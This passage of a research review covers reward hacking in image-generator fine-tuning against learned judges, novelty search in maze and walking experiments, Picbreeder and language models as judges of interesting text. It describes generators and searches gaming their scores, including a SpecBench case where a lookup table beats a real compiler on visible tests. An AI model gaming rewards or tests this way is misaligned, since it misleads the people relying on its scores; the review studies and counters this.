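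By 2023, ReFL and DRaFT fine-tuned image generators by passing gradients through the judge, while DDPO and DPOK used reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problems were already visible then. Models trained with DRaFT sometimes lost variety and repeated visual patterns specific to the judge. Some researchers suspected that gradient methods were more prone to this because they have direct access to the judge's gradients. Later studies found the same problems with reinforcement learning.

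### What the judges learned from

The simplest of the common judges is the aesthetic predictor, a small network that estimates a rating from features extracted by CLIP. It doesn't take the prompt into account. ImageReward, PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) do, and they learned from people's choices between images made for the same prompt. A standard way to train such a judge is to make the difference between two scores predict the choice:

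P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the judge's scores. A lead of one point then means that people should choose A about 73% of the time.

PickScore and HPS are versions of CLIP, and ImageReward builds on a similar network called BLIP. The more recent HPSv3 builds on a much larger vision-language model. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the judges on four collections of human choices. On average, ImageReward agreed with people on 65.3% of image pairs, PickScore on 69.5%, HPSv2 on 70.1% and HPSv3 on 74.8%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the remaining disagreement reflects inconsistent human choices, but even HPSv3 disagrees with the human choice about one time in four on images that nobody had optimized to raise its score.

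These comparisons also contain no information about variety, because they record which of two images people chose but not whether those people would want to see a hundred more like it.

### What changed as the scores rose

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that training on preference judges often led to recurring styles, colours and visual templates. Late in a long run with a judge of their own design, Liu, Yang and colleagues saw that the generator sometimes added people when the prompt had not mentioned any, and that it drifted towards animation unless the prompt asked for realism. They had noticed that the judge tended to score images with people higher. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, describe images with higher contrast and sharper but distorted features.

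Simplified backgrounds have a different cause. Liang and colleagues saw them when training on GenEval, a test that uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. The background doesn't count towards this score, so the generator could leave it out without scoring lower.

Hong and colleagues compared several scores for training Janus-Pro-1B, a generator that builds images piece by piece instead of removing noise. Training on HPS first made the colours vivid, then made the pictures oversaturated and unrealistic. Training on scores from an object detector, or from a model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Every version also produced images with structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's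 head.

To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such an error. HPS scored the image without the error higher in 108 pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The aesthetic predictor did so in only 84. ImageReward did best among the existing judges, with 133 correct and 7 ties. A generator could therefore raise its HPS or aesthetic score without learning to draw limbs correctly.

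Training on HPS also improved Janus-Pro in some ways, raising its scores on the WISE benchmark from 0.38 to 0.61 for aesthetics and from 0.36 to 0.45 for realism. The original model was weak enough that training on a judge with serious blind spots could still improve it.

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from a stronger generator, FLUX.1-dev, and measured variety as well as quality. They trained it on HPSv2.1 with the Flow-GRPO algorithm for 300 steps, then repeated the training with CLIP as a second judge. The last column of the table shows results for their own method, D²-Align, which used HPSv2.1 alone.

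| Measure | Original | HPS only | HPS and CLIP | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.42 | 5.89 | 6.06 | 6.45 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.276 | 0.251 |
| Range of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.133 | 0.253 |
| Variety of layouts | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.506 | 0.636 |
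| Variety of brightness, contrast and saturation | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.316 | 0.412 |

Training on HPS alone raised the HPS score by 18%, but lowered the aesthetic score by 8% and reduced the range of styles by 75%. Of the other judges' scores, ImageReward rose slightly and PickScore barely changed, so the loss of quality was much less clear than the loss of variety.

Twenty evaluators confirmed the loss of variety. They looked at 80 sets of images and picked which of five methods best showed the requested variety and avoided repetition. Random picks would give each method 20%. For lighting and colour, they picked the original model 26.7% of the time and the HPS-trained one 7.7%. For artistic style, they picked the original 18.2% of the time and the HPS-trained one 8.6%.

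Many of the prompts named a style or a kind of lighting, so some of this loss was also a failure to follow instructions. A user who asks for "black and white" and gets a glossy picture will be disappointed, even if the picture is attractive.

### Why good images can all look alike

The experiment by Liu, Liu and colleagues separates the two problems most clearly. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore without any safeguard. Image quality, as measured by four other automatic judges, did not fall, but visual variety collapsed.

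Training against a perfect judge can still narrow a generator to one style. Suppose a generator can draw a harbour in two styles, and people rate the watercolours at 0.80 and the photographs at 0.81. The average score is highest if the generator draws only photographs, even though people like the watercolours almost as much. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) shows mathematically that when the judge scores each image separately, training ends with all the probability on the kind of image that has the highest average score. It therefore bases the reward partly on how the images for one prompt differ from each other.

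Errors in the judge can make the sameness worse. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), judges are biased towards certain styles, compositions and colour schemes, and repeated optimization narrows the output towards them. Correcting the judge can remove its unjustified biases, but a separate mechanism is still needed to stop the generator from producing only a narrow range of high-scoring images.

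### The penalty for leaving the original model

The most common safeguard is a penalty based on the KL divergence. Instead of the average score alone, the training program maximizes

average score − β × KL(new model ‖ original model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a flow-matching model, the KL divergence at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the directions that the two models predict, so it is easy to compute.

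The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form. For two images x and y,

p(x)/p(y) = [p₀(x)/p₀(y)] × e^((R(x) − R(y))/β),

where p₀ is an image's probability under the original model and p its probability after training. If the original model draws both images equally often and x scores 0.1 higher, then with β = 0.1 the trained model draws x about 2.7 times as often as y. With β = 0.01, it draws x about 22,000 times as often.

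The formula shows why the penalty helps with both problems. Bizarre images start with a very low probability, so they need a much higher score to become common. Images with equal scores keep their original proportions, which preserves variety among them. But the penalty works the same way whether an image deserves its high score or the score results from the judge's error.

Researchers disagree about how much the penalty helps. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with a suitable β took longer to train but reached the same high score as one trained without a penalty, while keeping its image quality. They concluded that the penalty does more than stop training early. Liang and colleagues found that it mostly slows training down. Once models with and without the penalty reached similar scores, their images showed similar reward hacking. Liu, Liu and colleagues relied on automatic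 quality measures, whereas Liang and colleagues compared the character of the images, and the two groups may also have used penalties of different strength. It is therefore uncertain whether the penalty helps once scores are equal, but slowing the damage is still useful if somebody is checking the images.

*Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports that a moderate penalty reduced early reward hacking in a FLUX.2 model trained on four scores at once, and that all four final scores were at least as high as without the penalty.

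### Stopping early

Early stopping leaves the training method unchanged but requires a measure that the training doesn't use. Liu, Yang and colleagues used PickScore, which rose along with the optimized score at first, then stalled or fell as training continued. The images with unrequested people and animation came from step 780 of such a run.

A measure of quality can miss a loss of variety, though. In the PickScore experiment of Liu, Liu and colleagues, someone watching only the other judges' scores would have had no reason to stop training. To detect that loss, someone also has to compare several images for the same prompt, or for prompts that ask for different things.

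Yan, Cheng and colleagues apply the idea to the steps of generating a single image. By the late steps, the picture has largely settled, and further training mainly exaggerates details that raise the score. Their method, AdaScope, skips the early steps, when the picture is still mostly noise, and stops optimizing once the score no longer improves from one step to the next. This saves computation and limits the exaggeration, but it doesn't correct a judge that scores the wrong subject or style too highly.

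### More judges and better judges

Training on several judges at once helps when they make different mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, adding CLIP restored much of the lost variety, but the HPS score rose only about 60% as much as it did without CLIP. Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPS, CLIP and GenEval together. After the same number of training rounds, the HPS score reached 0.313 and the GenEval score 0.924, compared with 0.364 and 0.976 when each was the only judge. The images had richer backgrounds than those from the model trained on GenEval alone. Reward hacking was milder and started later, but it still appeared if training went on long enough.

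Extra judges can't correct a mistake they all share. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector, the images still had oversaturated colours and structural errors. They then added a judge for this problem, a vision-language model with a prompt tuned on about 200 example images. It scored the flawless image higher in 161 of 202 test pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the WISE score for realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the score for aesthetics from 0.61 to 0.55.

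Ba and colleagues argue that a weighted sum of judges is also flawed because it sets the same target for every prompt. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, and an unreachable target encourages shortcuts. Their method generates many images for each prompt and finds those that no other image beats on all the judges. It then trains the generator to make its weaker images more like these. The method also uses a vision-language model to check for early signs of trouble. If there are any, the program removes the faulty judge and returns to an earlier version of the generator. People preferred the results in nearly 80% of comparisons.

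Such improvements are more uneven than average scores show. With this method, about 48% of images improved on both of two judges, but only 17% improved on all four.

Ba and colleagues also suggest that accurate judges are harder to exploit. In their tests, CLIP predicted 60.3% of human choices and HPS 72.9%, while two judges called ICT and HP predicted 87.6% and 88.5%. But a judge that is accurate on ordinary images can still miss a decline that other judges measure. When the researchers trained a generator on CLIP alone, ICT's score rose by 6.2% even as the scores of HPS and HP fell. ICT was apparently responding to the better match between image and prompt.

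Chen and colleagues designed D²-Align to correct a judge rather than replace it. They noticed that HPS gave glossy images higher scores than people would, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of such an image. They learned a fixed adjustment to the judge's internal representation of the prompt, rather than picking words by hand, and trained the generator on the adjusted score. Twenty evaluators compared its images with those of four other models, including the original, on 100 prompts, and chose D²-Align's image as the best overall 48.2% of the time.

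D²-Align didn't reward variety, yet its output was more varied than the original model's on every measure in the table. This suggests that the judge's bias caused much of the sameness. D²-Align raised the HPS score less than ordinary training did, but weaker optimization alone doesn't seem to explain its variety, because the model trained on HPS and CLIP had the same HPS score of 0.343 and a much narrower range of styles.

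### GARDO's selective penalty

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, applies the KL penalty only to the images whose scores look most suspicious, roughly a tenth of them. An image's suspicion score is the share of the other images in the batch that it beats on the optimized score, minus the average share it beats on two other judges. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the optimized score but only 30% and 40% on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.6.

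The program also periodically replaces the "original" model in the penalty with a recent copy of the generator. This lets the generator keep improving instead of being held near its starting point, but many small changes that the penalty allows can add up to a large one.

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. HPSv3 and PickScore took no part in the training.

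| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| Ordinary penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty gave the best HPSv3 and PickScore results but the slowest progress on GenEval. GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval with much less damage than training without a penalty, although its images scored slightly below the original model's on both judges. The comparison uses the same number of training steps for each method, so it doesn't show how the ordinary penalty would compare if training continued until its GenEval score also reached 0.95.

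GARDO also drops the division by the standard deviation from GRPO's advantage formula. With that division, scores of 0.3198, 0.3199, 0.3200 and 0.3203 produce the same advantages as 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.35, so the generator learns just as strongly from differences that are probably meaningless. Without a penalty, this change alone raised HPSv3 only slightly, from 6.73 to 6.91.

### Does rewarding diversity reduce reward hacking?

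GARDO's diversity term resembles novelty search. GARDO uses the DINOv3 network to extract features from each image in a group of 24, then measures the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour. It multiplies positive advantages by this distance. If two images have the same positive advantage, one at a distance of 0.30 therefore counts six times as much as one at 0.05. The distance is a novelty score with k = 1, but GARDO keeps no archive of earlier images, so the generator can get the same bonus again for similar images in the next round.

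An image with a below-average score gains nothing from being unusual, so the generator has no incentive to produce static that the judge scores poorly. But if the judge overrates an unusual image, the bonus amplifies that error. In principle, the generator could learn to exploit the judge in many styles instead of one.

The results suggest that the diversity term improved the images and didn't just make their errors more varied. In the GenEval experiment, adding it raised HPSv3 from 8.61 to 9.27 and PickScore from 22.10 to 22.34, with no loss on GenEval. In a second experiment, which rewarded legible text in images, it raised HPSv3 from 9.22 to 9.75, while PickScore stayed the same. If the generator had only found more ways to exploit the score, there would be no obvious reason for an independent judge to rate the images higher. The improvement was partial, however, since HPSv3 fell to 9.51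 and diversity fell slightly in a longer run on the text task.

The evidence is limited for art because the optimized scores came from programs that check objects and text, not from aesthetic judges. The independent judges may share blind spots, and He and colleagues report no human ratings. They also measured diversity with the same image features that they rewarded, so the rise to 24.95 partly reflects the generator learning to satisfy this measure and doesn't establish that people would see more variety than in the original model's images.

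Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, tested a related method on the aesthetic predictor itself. Their method encourages variety only in the middle steps of generating an image, when the main structure is forming but can still change, and discourages further changes in the late steps. They compared methods at the same aesthetic score, using 12 other measures. Theirs did better on fidelity and diversity, which supports the idea that a generator can reach a given score with less damage to both. But the method changes the training at every stage, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from encouraging variety.

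## Experiments: novelty search against goal-directed search

The diversity bonuses for image generators are used alongside a judge's score. Lehman and Stanley removed the score from selection and tested whether novelty alone could solve a task. They used simulated robots, and it is easier to check whether a robot has reached the exit of a maze than to judge the quality of a picture.

### Two mazes

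Lehman and Stanley published their first results in 2008 and extended them in 2011. In their experiments, a small neural network steers each robot through a maze. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest wall, and four more give the rough direction of the exit. The network's two outputs turn the robot and drive it forward. The robot has 400 time steps and succeeds if it finishes within five units of the exit.

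An algorithm called NEAT evolved the networks. It starts with small ones and occasionally adds neurons and connections. Each run could try up to 250,000 networks, and the researchers compared three ways of scoring them:

- Goal-directed search scored a robot at 300 minus its final distance from the exit.
- Novelty search described a robot by its final position and rewarded it for stopping far from where others had stopped.
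- As a control, random selection gave every robot a random score.

| Maze | Method | Successful runs (of 40) | Average trials until success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty search | 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Goal-directed search | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Random selection | 21 | not reported |
| Hard | Novelty search | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Goal-directed search | 3 | not reported |
| Hard | Random selection | 4 | not reported |

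In the hard maze, scoring robots by their distance from the exit worked no better than scoring them at random.

### How the score misleads the search

The hard maze is a clear case of deception. Suppose one robot stops in a dead end 40 units from the exit, and another stops on the real route but 150 units away. Goal-directed search scores them 260 and 150 and keeps breeding from the first, although that robot would have to turn back to make progress. Under novelty search, stopping in the dead end scores lower once several robots have done it, so the second robot becomes more likely to reproduce.

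Novelty search works here only if the behaviour description distinguishes robots in dead ends from robots on the real route. Lehman and Stanley tested this by using the distance score itself as the description, so a robot was novel if its distance from the exit was unusual. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots at the same distance from the exit counted as identical, so a robot on the real route might not count as novel if another had already reached the same distance in a dead end.

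Making the description less precise did much less harm. The researchers laid a grid over the maze and recorded only the square in which each robot stopped. They tried 24 grids, the coarsest with four squares, and only 4 of 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 trials. Runs with the slowest grid, which had 16 squares, took an average of 117,107 trials, about three times as many as runs that used exact positions.

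The goal still influenced the experiment through the choice of behavior description. *Quality Diversity* points out that a final position determines the distance from the exit, so the description contained all the information in the score used by goal-directed search, and more. Novelty search found the solution, but the experiment still used a measure of the goal to identify it.

### Learning to walk

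The walking task was harder because almost every early robot fell over. The simulated robot had two legs, with hips that moved in two directions and knees that moved in one. Its network's only inputs were whether each foot was touching the ground. A trial ended when the robot fell or after 15 simulated seconds. Goal-directed search rewarded the square of the distance travelled, while novelty search compared the robots' positions at one-second intervals.

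Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search travelled an average of 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 metres for goal-directed search. The longest distance was 13.7 metres for novelty search and 6.8 metres for goal-directed search. Novelty search was less consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04.

About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, whereas more than 40% of the goal-directed runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. A robot that begins to swing its legs rhythmically may fall sooner than one that topples forward. Toppling then earns a higher distance score, even though a good walker needs rhythm.

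Evolution can get stuck in a similar way in T-mazes, which psychologists use to study learning in rats. The reward lies in one of two arms and may change sides, so a robot has to learn from experience where to turn to do well. A robot that always turns the same way still finds some of the rewards, and evolution may settle on this habit before any ability to learn appears. Lehman and Stanley's *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) cites work in which novelty-based methods helped evolve networks that do learn.

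### Where novelty search struggles

When the hard maze was missing two of its outer walls, so that robots could wander off, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and goal-directed search in 2. The difference is not significant.

The original mazes might also have favored novelty search, since the researchers had designed them to be deceptive. Lehman and Stanley therefore generated 360 random mazes whose shortest routes varied in length. Instead of neural networks, they evolved short programs built from commands such as "turn left" and "move forward". They ran each method ten times on each maze. Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than goal-directed search or random selection, so its advantage doesn't depend on hand-picked examples.

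However, every method did worse as the routes grew longer, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route exceeded 80 steps. Novelty search extended the range of problems the researchers could solve, but it did not reliably reach distant goals.

Novelty search also doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one, because a robot that reaches the exit by a clumsy route has the same final position as one that gets there efficiently. Lehman and Stanley suggest improving the most promising results afterwards with a goal-directed search.

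Some of the algorithm's details mattered less than expected. Limiting the archive to 250 robots, the size of the population, did not hurt performance in the hard maze, and novelty search solved it in all 40 runs. On the spiral problem, however, small archives failed. Gomes and colleagues found that a simple algorithm with networks of fixed size could match NEAT if its mutation rate was well chosen. Novelty search explored behaviours more evenly when mutations were rarer.

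### Adding a minimal criterion or a goal

One way to narrow an overly large space of behaviours is to set a *minimal criterion*, a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet to reproduce. *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010) bases the idea on natural evolution, in which all successful organisms must survive and reproduce but can do so in many ways. In the maze without outer walls, for example, a program could exclude any robot that had left the maze from reproduction. Robots inside would still compete only on novelty.

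Lehman and Stanley report that excluding some behaviours can speed up a search when large parts of the space are uninteresting. But the designer has to know which behaviours to exclude. A criterion that is too strict may exclude every early candidate, or the ones that would have led to a solution.

Gomes and colleagues tested a version that sets the criterion automatically. In each generation, it gives no credit for novelty to robots that score below the median for closeness to the exit. It did better than pure novelty search in two mazes where closeness was a fairly good guide, but worse in two highly deceptive ones. It probably did worse there because the criterion relied on the same misleading score as goal-directed search, and so excluded robots on the real route.

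Across six mazes, two methods that combined novelty with closeness to the goal succeeded significantly more often than using either measure alone. One method gave each robot the average of its novelty and closeness scores, after putting both on the same scale. The other, NSGA-II, favours robots that no other robot beats on both measures at once. NSGA-II also explored the mazes almost as evenly as pure novelty search. In the averaging method, giving novelty 75% of the weight was significantly worse than giving it 50%, and hardly better than using novelty alone.

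An earlier study by Jean-Baptiste Mouret gave a more mixed result. According to Lehman and Stanley, Mouret repeated their maze experiment and found that searching for novelty alone reached a solution fastest, while adding the goal produced more exact solutions. How much a goal helps probably depends on how deceptive its score is.

### Re-evolving Picbreeder's images

Picbreeder's users found many recognizable pictures without a common target. A well-known example is a skull. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who chose those images were not trying to breed a skull.

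Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a computer could find six Picbreeder images again when given them as targets. They used the site's own version of NEAT but replaced the user with a formula that compared each candidate with the target, using the brightness of every pixel and the differences between neighbouring pixels. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

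| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations in successful runs | Connections in original network | Average connections in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

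The skull's line of descent on Picbreeder took 74 generations, or about 1,100 images, while each failed attempt to re-evolve it went through 4.5 million. The drawing method could produce a skull, so the difficulty lay in how the search chose which images to use as parents.

Woolley and Stanley answer the objection that the formula measured similarity poorly by arguing that a better one would have made things worse. The early ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye, so a more accurate comparison would have scored them even lower. This is a good reply for visual resemblance, but the experiment tested only one formula and one target at a time. The Innovation Engine later evolved a recognizable skull and butterfly by selecting for fixed categories, though it could switch among 1,000 categories and did not have to match a particular picture.

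The comparison is also lopsided because the researchers chose their targets after Picbreeder had found them. According to Stanley, the site had almost 10,000 evolved images after seven years. Nobody had needed it to produce this skull, and another interesting picture would have done as well. An automatic search that must match one picture has a much harder task. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the site found the skull only once, but they argue that its real achievement is a steady supply of interesting images, and that researchers should judge search algorithms by this ability too.

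The experiment tested fixed targets and did not include novelty search. On Picbreeder, people selected the images. They could recognize a promising shape and change their minds about what to pursue, which the formula could not do. The experiment therefore changed both the selector and the target. Woolley and Stanley have some evidence that the target itself matters, because users who come to the site with a specific picture in mind often find it frustrating. But even users without a target chose images that appealed to them. Picbreeder's success is evidence for following many people's changing tastes, but it doesn't show that a program rewarding only difference would have found the same pictures.

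### The same picture from different networks

Even when the automatic search reached its target, the resulting networks were larger than the originals. Woolley and Stanley think this is because a search with a target rewards small local corrections, each of which adds another piece to the network.

For example, two networks might draw identical faces in different ways. One might calculate the distance from the vertical centre line and use it to draw both eyes at once, while the other draws each eye separately. A single mutation to the first network could widen both eyes, but the second would need two matching mutations. The first network is therefore a better starting point for new faces.

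Novelty search also tended to find smaller networks. In the medium maze, its solutions had an average of 24.6 connections, compared with 66.7 for goal-directed search. For the walking robots, the averages were about 88 and 273. Some of the difference may simply be due to longer searches, since NEAT keeps adding structure as a search goes on. Goal-directed search took about three times as long in the medium maze, and the search for the crescent took thousands of generations instead of 12.

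In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley compared Picbreeder's networks with networks trained to draw the same images by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights slightly to reduce its error. The internal structures were radically different. The researchers suspect that conventional training produces "fractured entangled" representations, in which the network splits up what belongs together and mixes what should be separate.

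They acknowledge that drawing small pictures is a toy problem and do not claim that Picbreeder's way of searching is superior. The comparison also can't show that the lack of a target caused the difference in the networks' structure. Picbreeder's networks grew gradually, changed by mutation and descended from images people had chosen, and any of these could have affected their structure.

### The case against objectives

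From the mazes and Picbreeder, Lehman and Stanley draw the much broader conclusion that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". They reason that a search can reach a distant goal only through intermediate steps, which they call stepping stones. These need not resemble the goal, just as the flatworm ancestors of humans did not resemble people. A score that measures resemblance to the goal will therefore reject some necessary steps. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to know in advance which steps to reward instead.

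Lehman and Stanley also argue that a single fixed goal eventually stops innovation. If the goal is deceptive, the search gets stuck, and if it isn't, the search ends when it succeeds. They contrast this with natural evolution and human culture, which keep innovating without a single fixed goal. They suspect that a search can either aim for something specific but modest or discover many interesting things that nobody asked for. They do not claim that novelty search can reach any ambitious goal, and they warn against reading their results as proof that it is better than goal-directed search.

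One weakness is that Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the goal in a reasonable time. This makes very ambitious goals deceptive almost by definition. But a search can also fail because good solutions are extremely rare, even if the score never leads it away from them. The random mazes partly avoid this problem because Lehman and Stanley measured difficulty by the length of the route. Their examples from nature and culture are weaker evidence because they leave out the undirected searches that failed.

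The results of Gomes and colleagues support the view that a misleading goal can still contain useful information. Methods that combined the goal with novelty search succeeded more often than novelty search alone. If the goal itself were the problem, adding it should have made the results worse. The mistake may be relying on the goal's score for every decision, rather than having a goal at all. Lehman and Stanley also suggested combining novelty search with goal-directed search, so the disagreement is narrower than the phrase "abandoning objectives" implies.

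The reply is strongest for problems like these mazes, where closeness to the exit is often a useful guide, and less convincing for the skull. A score for similarity to the finished picture gave little reason to prefer the crescent or the doughnut, so adding it to a novelty score might not have helped. None of these studies tested a combined method on the Picbreeder targets.

Another possible reply is to use a better score, such as the remaining distance along the corridors, which would no longer reward entering dead ends. But calculating that distance requires a map of the maze, and nobody has the equivalent of a map for an ambitious problem.

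Lehman and Stanley address the objection that novelty is itself an objective. They argue that an objective, in the usual sense, describes where in the space a search should go, whereas novelty favours no fixed place.

### Misleading scores and exploitable judges

Deception and reward hacking are different flaws in a score. In the hard maze, the highest scores are correct, because a robot can earn them only by reaching the exit, but following the score doesn't lead there. In reward hacking, the search reaches high scores, but they are wrong. Someone who watched only the scores would see that the maze search had failed but would believe that the reward-hacking search had succeeded.

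Exploring more widely can therefore help a search overcome deception, but it can also make reward hacking worse. In the maze, it helps the search escape dead ends and reach the exit. If a judge gives its highest scores to static, wider exploration may help the search find static. Methods that combine novelty with a score could be especially prone to this, since they avoid getting stuck while still favouring whatever the judge overrates. The maze experiments could not show this effect because their test for success had no comparable error.

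A reward hack can also be a dead end. In SpecBench, the search discarded a real compiler in favour of the lookup table, but adding more stored answers would never have turned the table into a working compiler. A search that also rewarded difference might have kept the real compiler and improved it. But the lookup table could still have won if the visible tests had decided the final winner.

The walking experiment comes closest to testing whether novelty search avoids shortcuts. A robot that topples forward gains distance without really walking, and goal-directed search often ended with robots that took only a few steps. Novelty search did so less often, which suggests that removing the pressure to score well can prevent a search from getting stuck on a shortcut. However, the researchers still used distance to pick the best robot from each run, and this worked because the robots that travelled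 farthest really did walk. With an aesthetic judge, the highest-scoring image in a varied collection may be the one that the judge overrates most. A direct test would run both kinds of search on images, use the same flawed judge to select the best images from each, and ask people to rate them.

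## Experiments: AI models as judges of what is interesting

A search for novelty needs a measure of difference, and hand-made measures often reward trivial variety. A household robot rewarded for each new task it learns could go on rearranging silverware into slightly different patterns forever. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use this example in *OMNI* to argue that no simple formula has captured what makes a task interesting. People write a great deal about what interests and bores them, so the researchers used language models trained on that writing to judge which tasks are interesting. They call such a model a *model of interestingness*. Like the aesthetic judges, it is learned, but it estimates what people would find new and worthwhile.

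### A language model that writes, rates and sorts

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, adapted MAP-Elites to creative writing by giving language models the jobs that had needed hand-written formulas. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick a stored text at random and put it in a prompt with a few other examples. A language model then writes a new text of the same kind.
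2. Ask another model whether the new text is a good one on the requested topic. Its quality score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much more probable the answer "yes" is than "no".
3. Ask about a feature, such as whether a story is romance or horror. The probabilities of the two answers place the text in one of 20 cells, each of which keeps only its highest-scoring text.

The researchers compared methods by QD score, the sum of the best quality score in each cell. For example, twenty cells holding texts that score 0.6 give a total of 12, more than the 10 from ten cells holding perfect texts. On opinion pieces about vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician, the method scored significantly higher than four simpler methods.

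Those scores came from the same judge that had guided the search, so the researchers also asked co-authors and colleagues to rate texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two readers rated each of 15 texts per method on a scale from 1 to 5. The evolved texts averaged 3.90, while texts from a model that saw the same three hand-written examples every time, with no search, averaged 4.13. On a measure of quality and variety combined, based on the readers' answers, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.772 and 0.767. The search was not clearly better than plain prompting according to readers, although it had scored much higher with the judge.

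A search that kept only the highest-scoring texts, regardless of kind, did worse with readers, at 3.53. Overoptimization might explain the drop, but shuffling the three examples, again with no search, gave 3.50, so the prompt may explain it equally well.

The relation between readers' ratings and the judge's scores is more direct evidence of reward hacking. The ratings generally rose with the scores, but the correlation disappeared for texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings that earned near-perfect scores without making the texts better.

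A cruder judge was easier to exploit. It used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to score each text by its closeness to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts came to resemble the phrase. Readers rated five texts from each of four versions of the search at 1.85 on average, compared with about 3.2 when a language model was the judge.

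The model sorted texts fairly accurately. It agreed with a reader about a text's category 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. But accurate sorting doesn't guarantee worthwhile variety. When the researchers sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters interact.

In a further test, GPT-4 wrote poems, rated them from 1 to 10 and sorted them by five forms and five moods. Evolving poems by rewriting earlier ones gave a QD score of 130, compared with 76 for the same number of unrelated poems. The search still produced no poems for some combinations of form and mood, including limericks, so the researchers told the model which form and mood to write next. This helped, but requesting new poems with randomly chosen forms and moods did equally well. Evolution may therefore add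 little when a designer can list the desired kinds of poem and a model can write each one on request.

Later systems have raised these scores further. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) evolves the numerical form of a prompt instead of its words. On creative writing, it reached a QD score of 63.3, compared with 44.8 for Bradley and colleagues' method, and filled 52% of the cells instead of 37%. The texts also shared fewer phrases. None of these metrics measures whether readers find the texts better or more interestingly different.

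### Learning difference from comparisons

In Bradley and colleagues' method, the designer still chooses which differences count. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the measure of difference from people's judgements. A person sees three candidates and decides which of the last two is more similar to the first. The program turns each candidate into a short list of numbers, z, and adjusts the conversion to fit the answers. If the person picks the second candidate, the program reduces

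max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where D is the distance between two lists and m is a safety margin. Suppose that m is 0.1, the second candidate is 0.6 away from the first, and the third is 0.4 away. The penalty is 0.3, and it reaches zero once the third candidate is at least 0.1 farther away than the second. MAP-Elites then uses the numbers as its behaviour description.

The earliest comparisons are between random and mostly poor candidates, so a measure learned from them may not distinguish between good ones. As the search proceeds, the program therefore samples the archive again, collects more comparisons, and adjusts the measure.

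Ding and colleagues first tested this on a simulated robot arm, where a program answered the questions by comparing the positions of the arm's tip. With repeated relearning, the final archive had a QD score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 31.8 when the measure was learned only once. Using the tip's position directly gave 74.8. In a maze, relearning made no clear difference to the final archive's QD score (22.5 against 23.7), and both scores were far below the 42.7 from using the robot's true position. Relearning helped the search visit more of the maze, but the archive didn't keep everything the search found.

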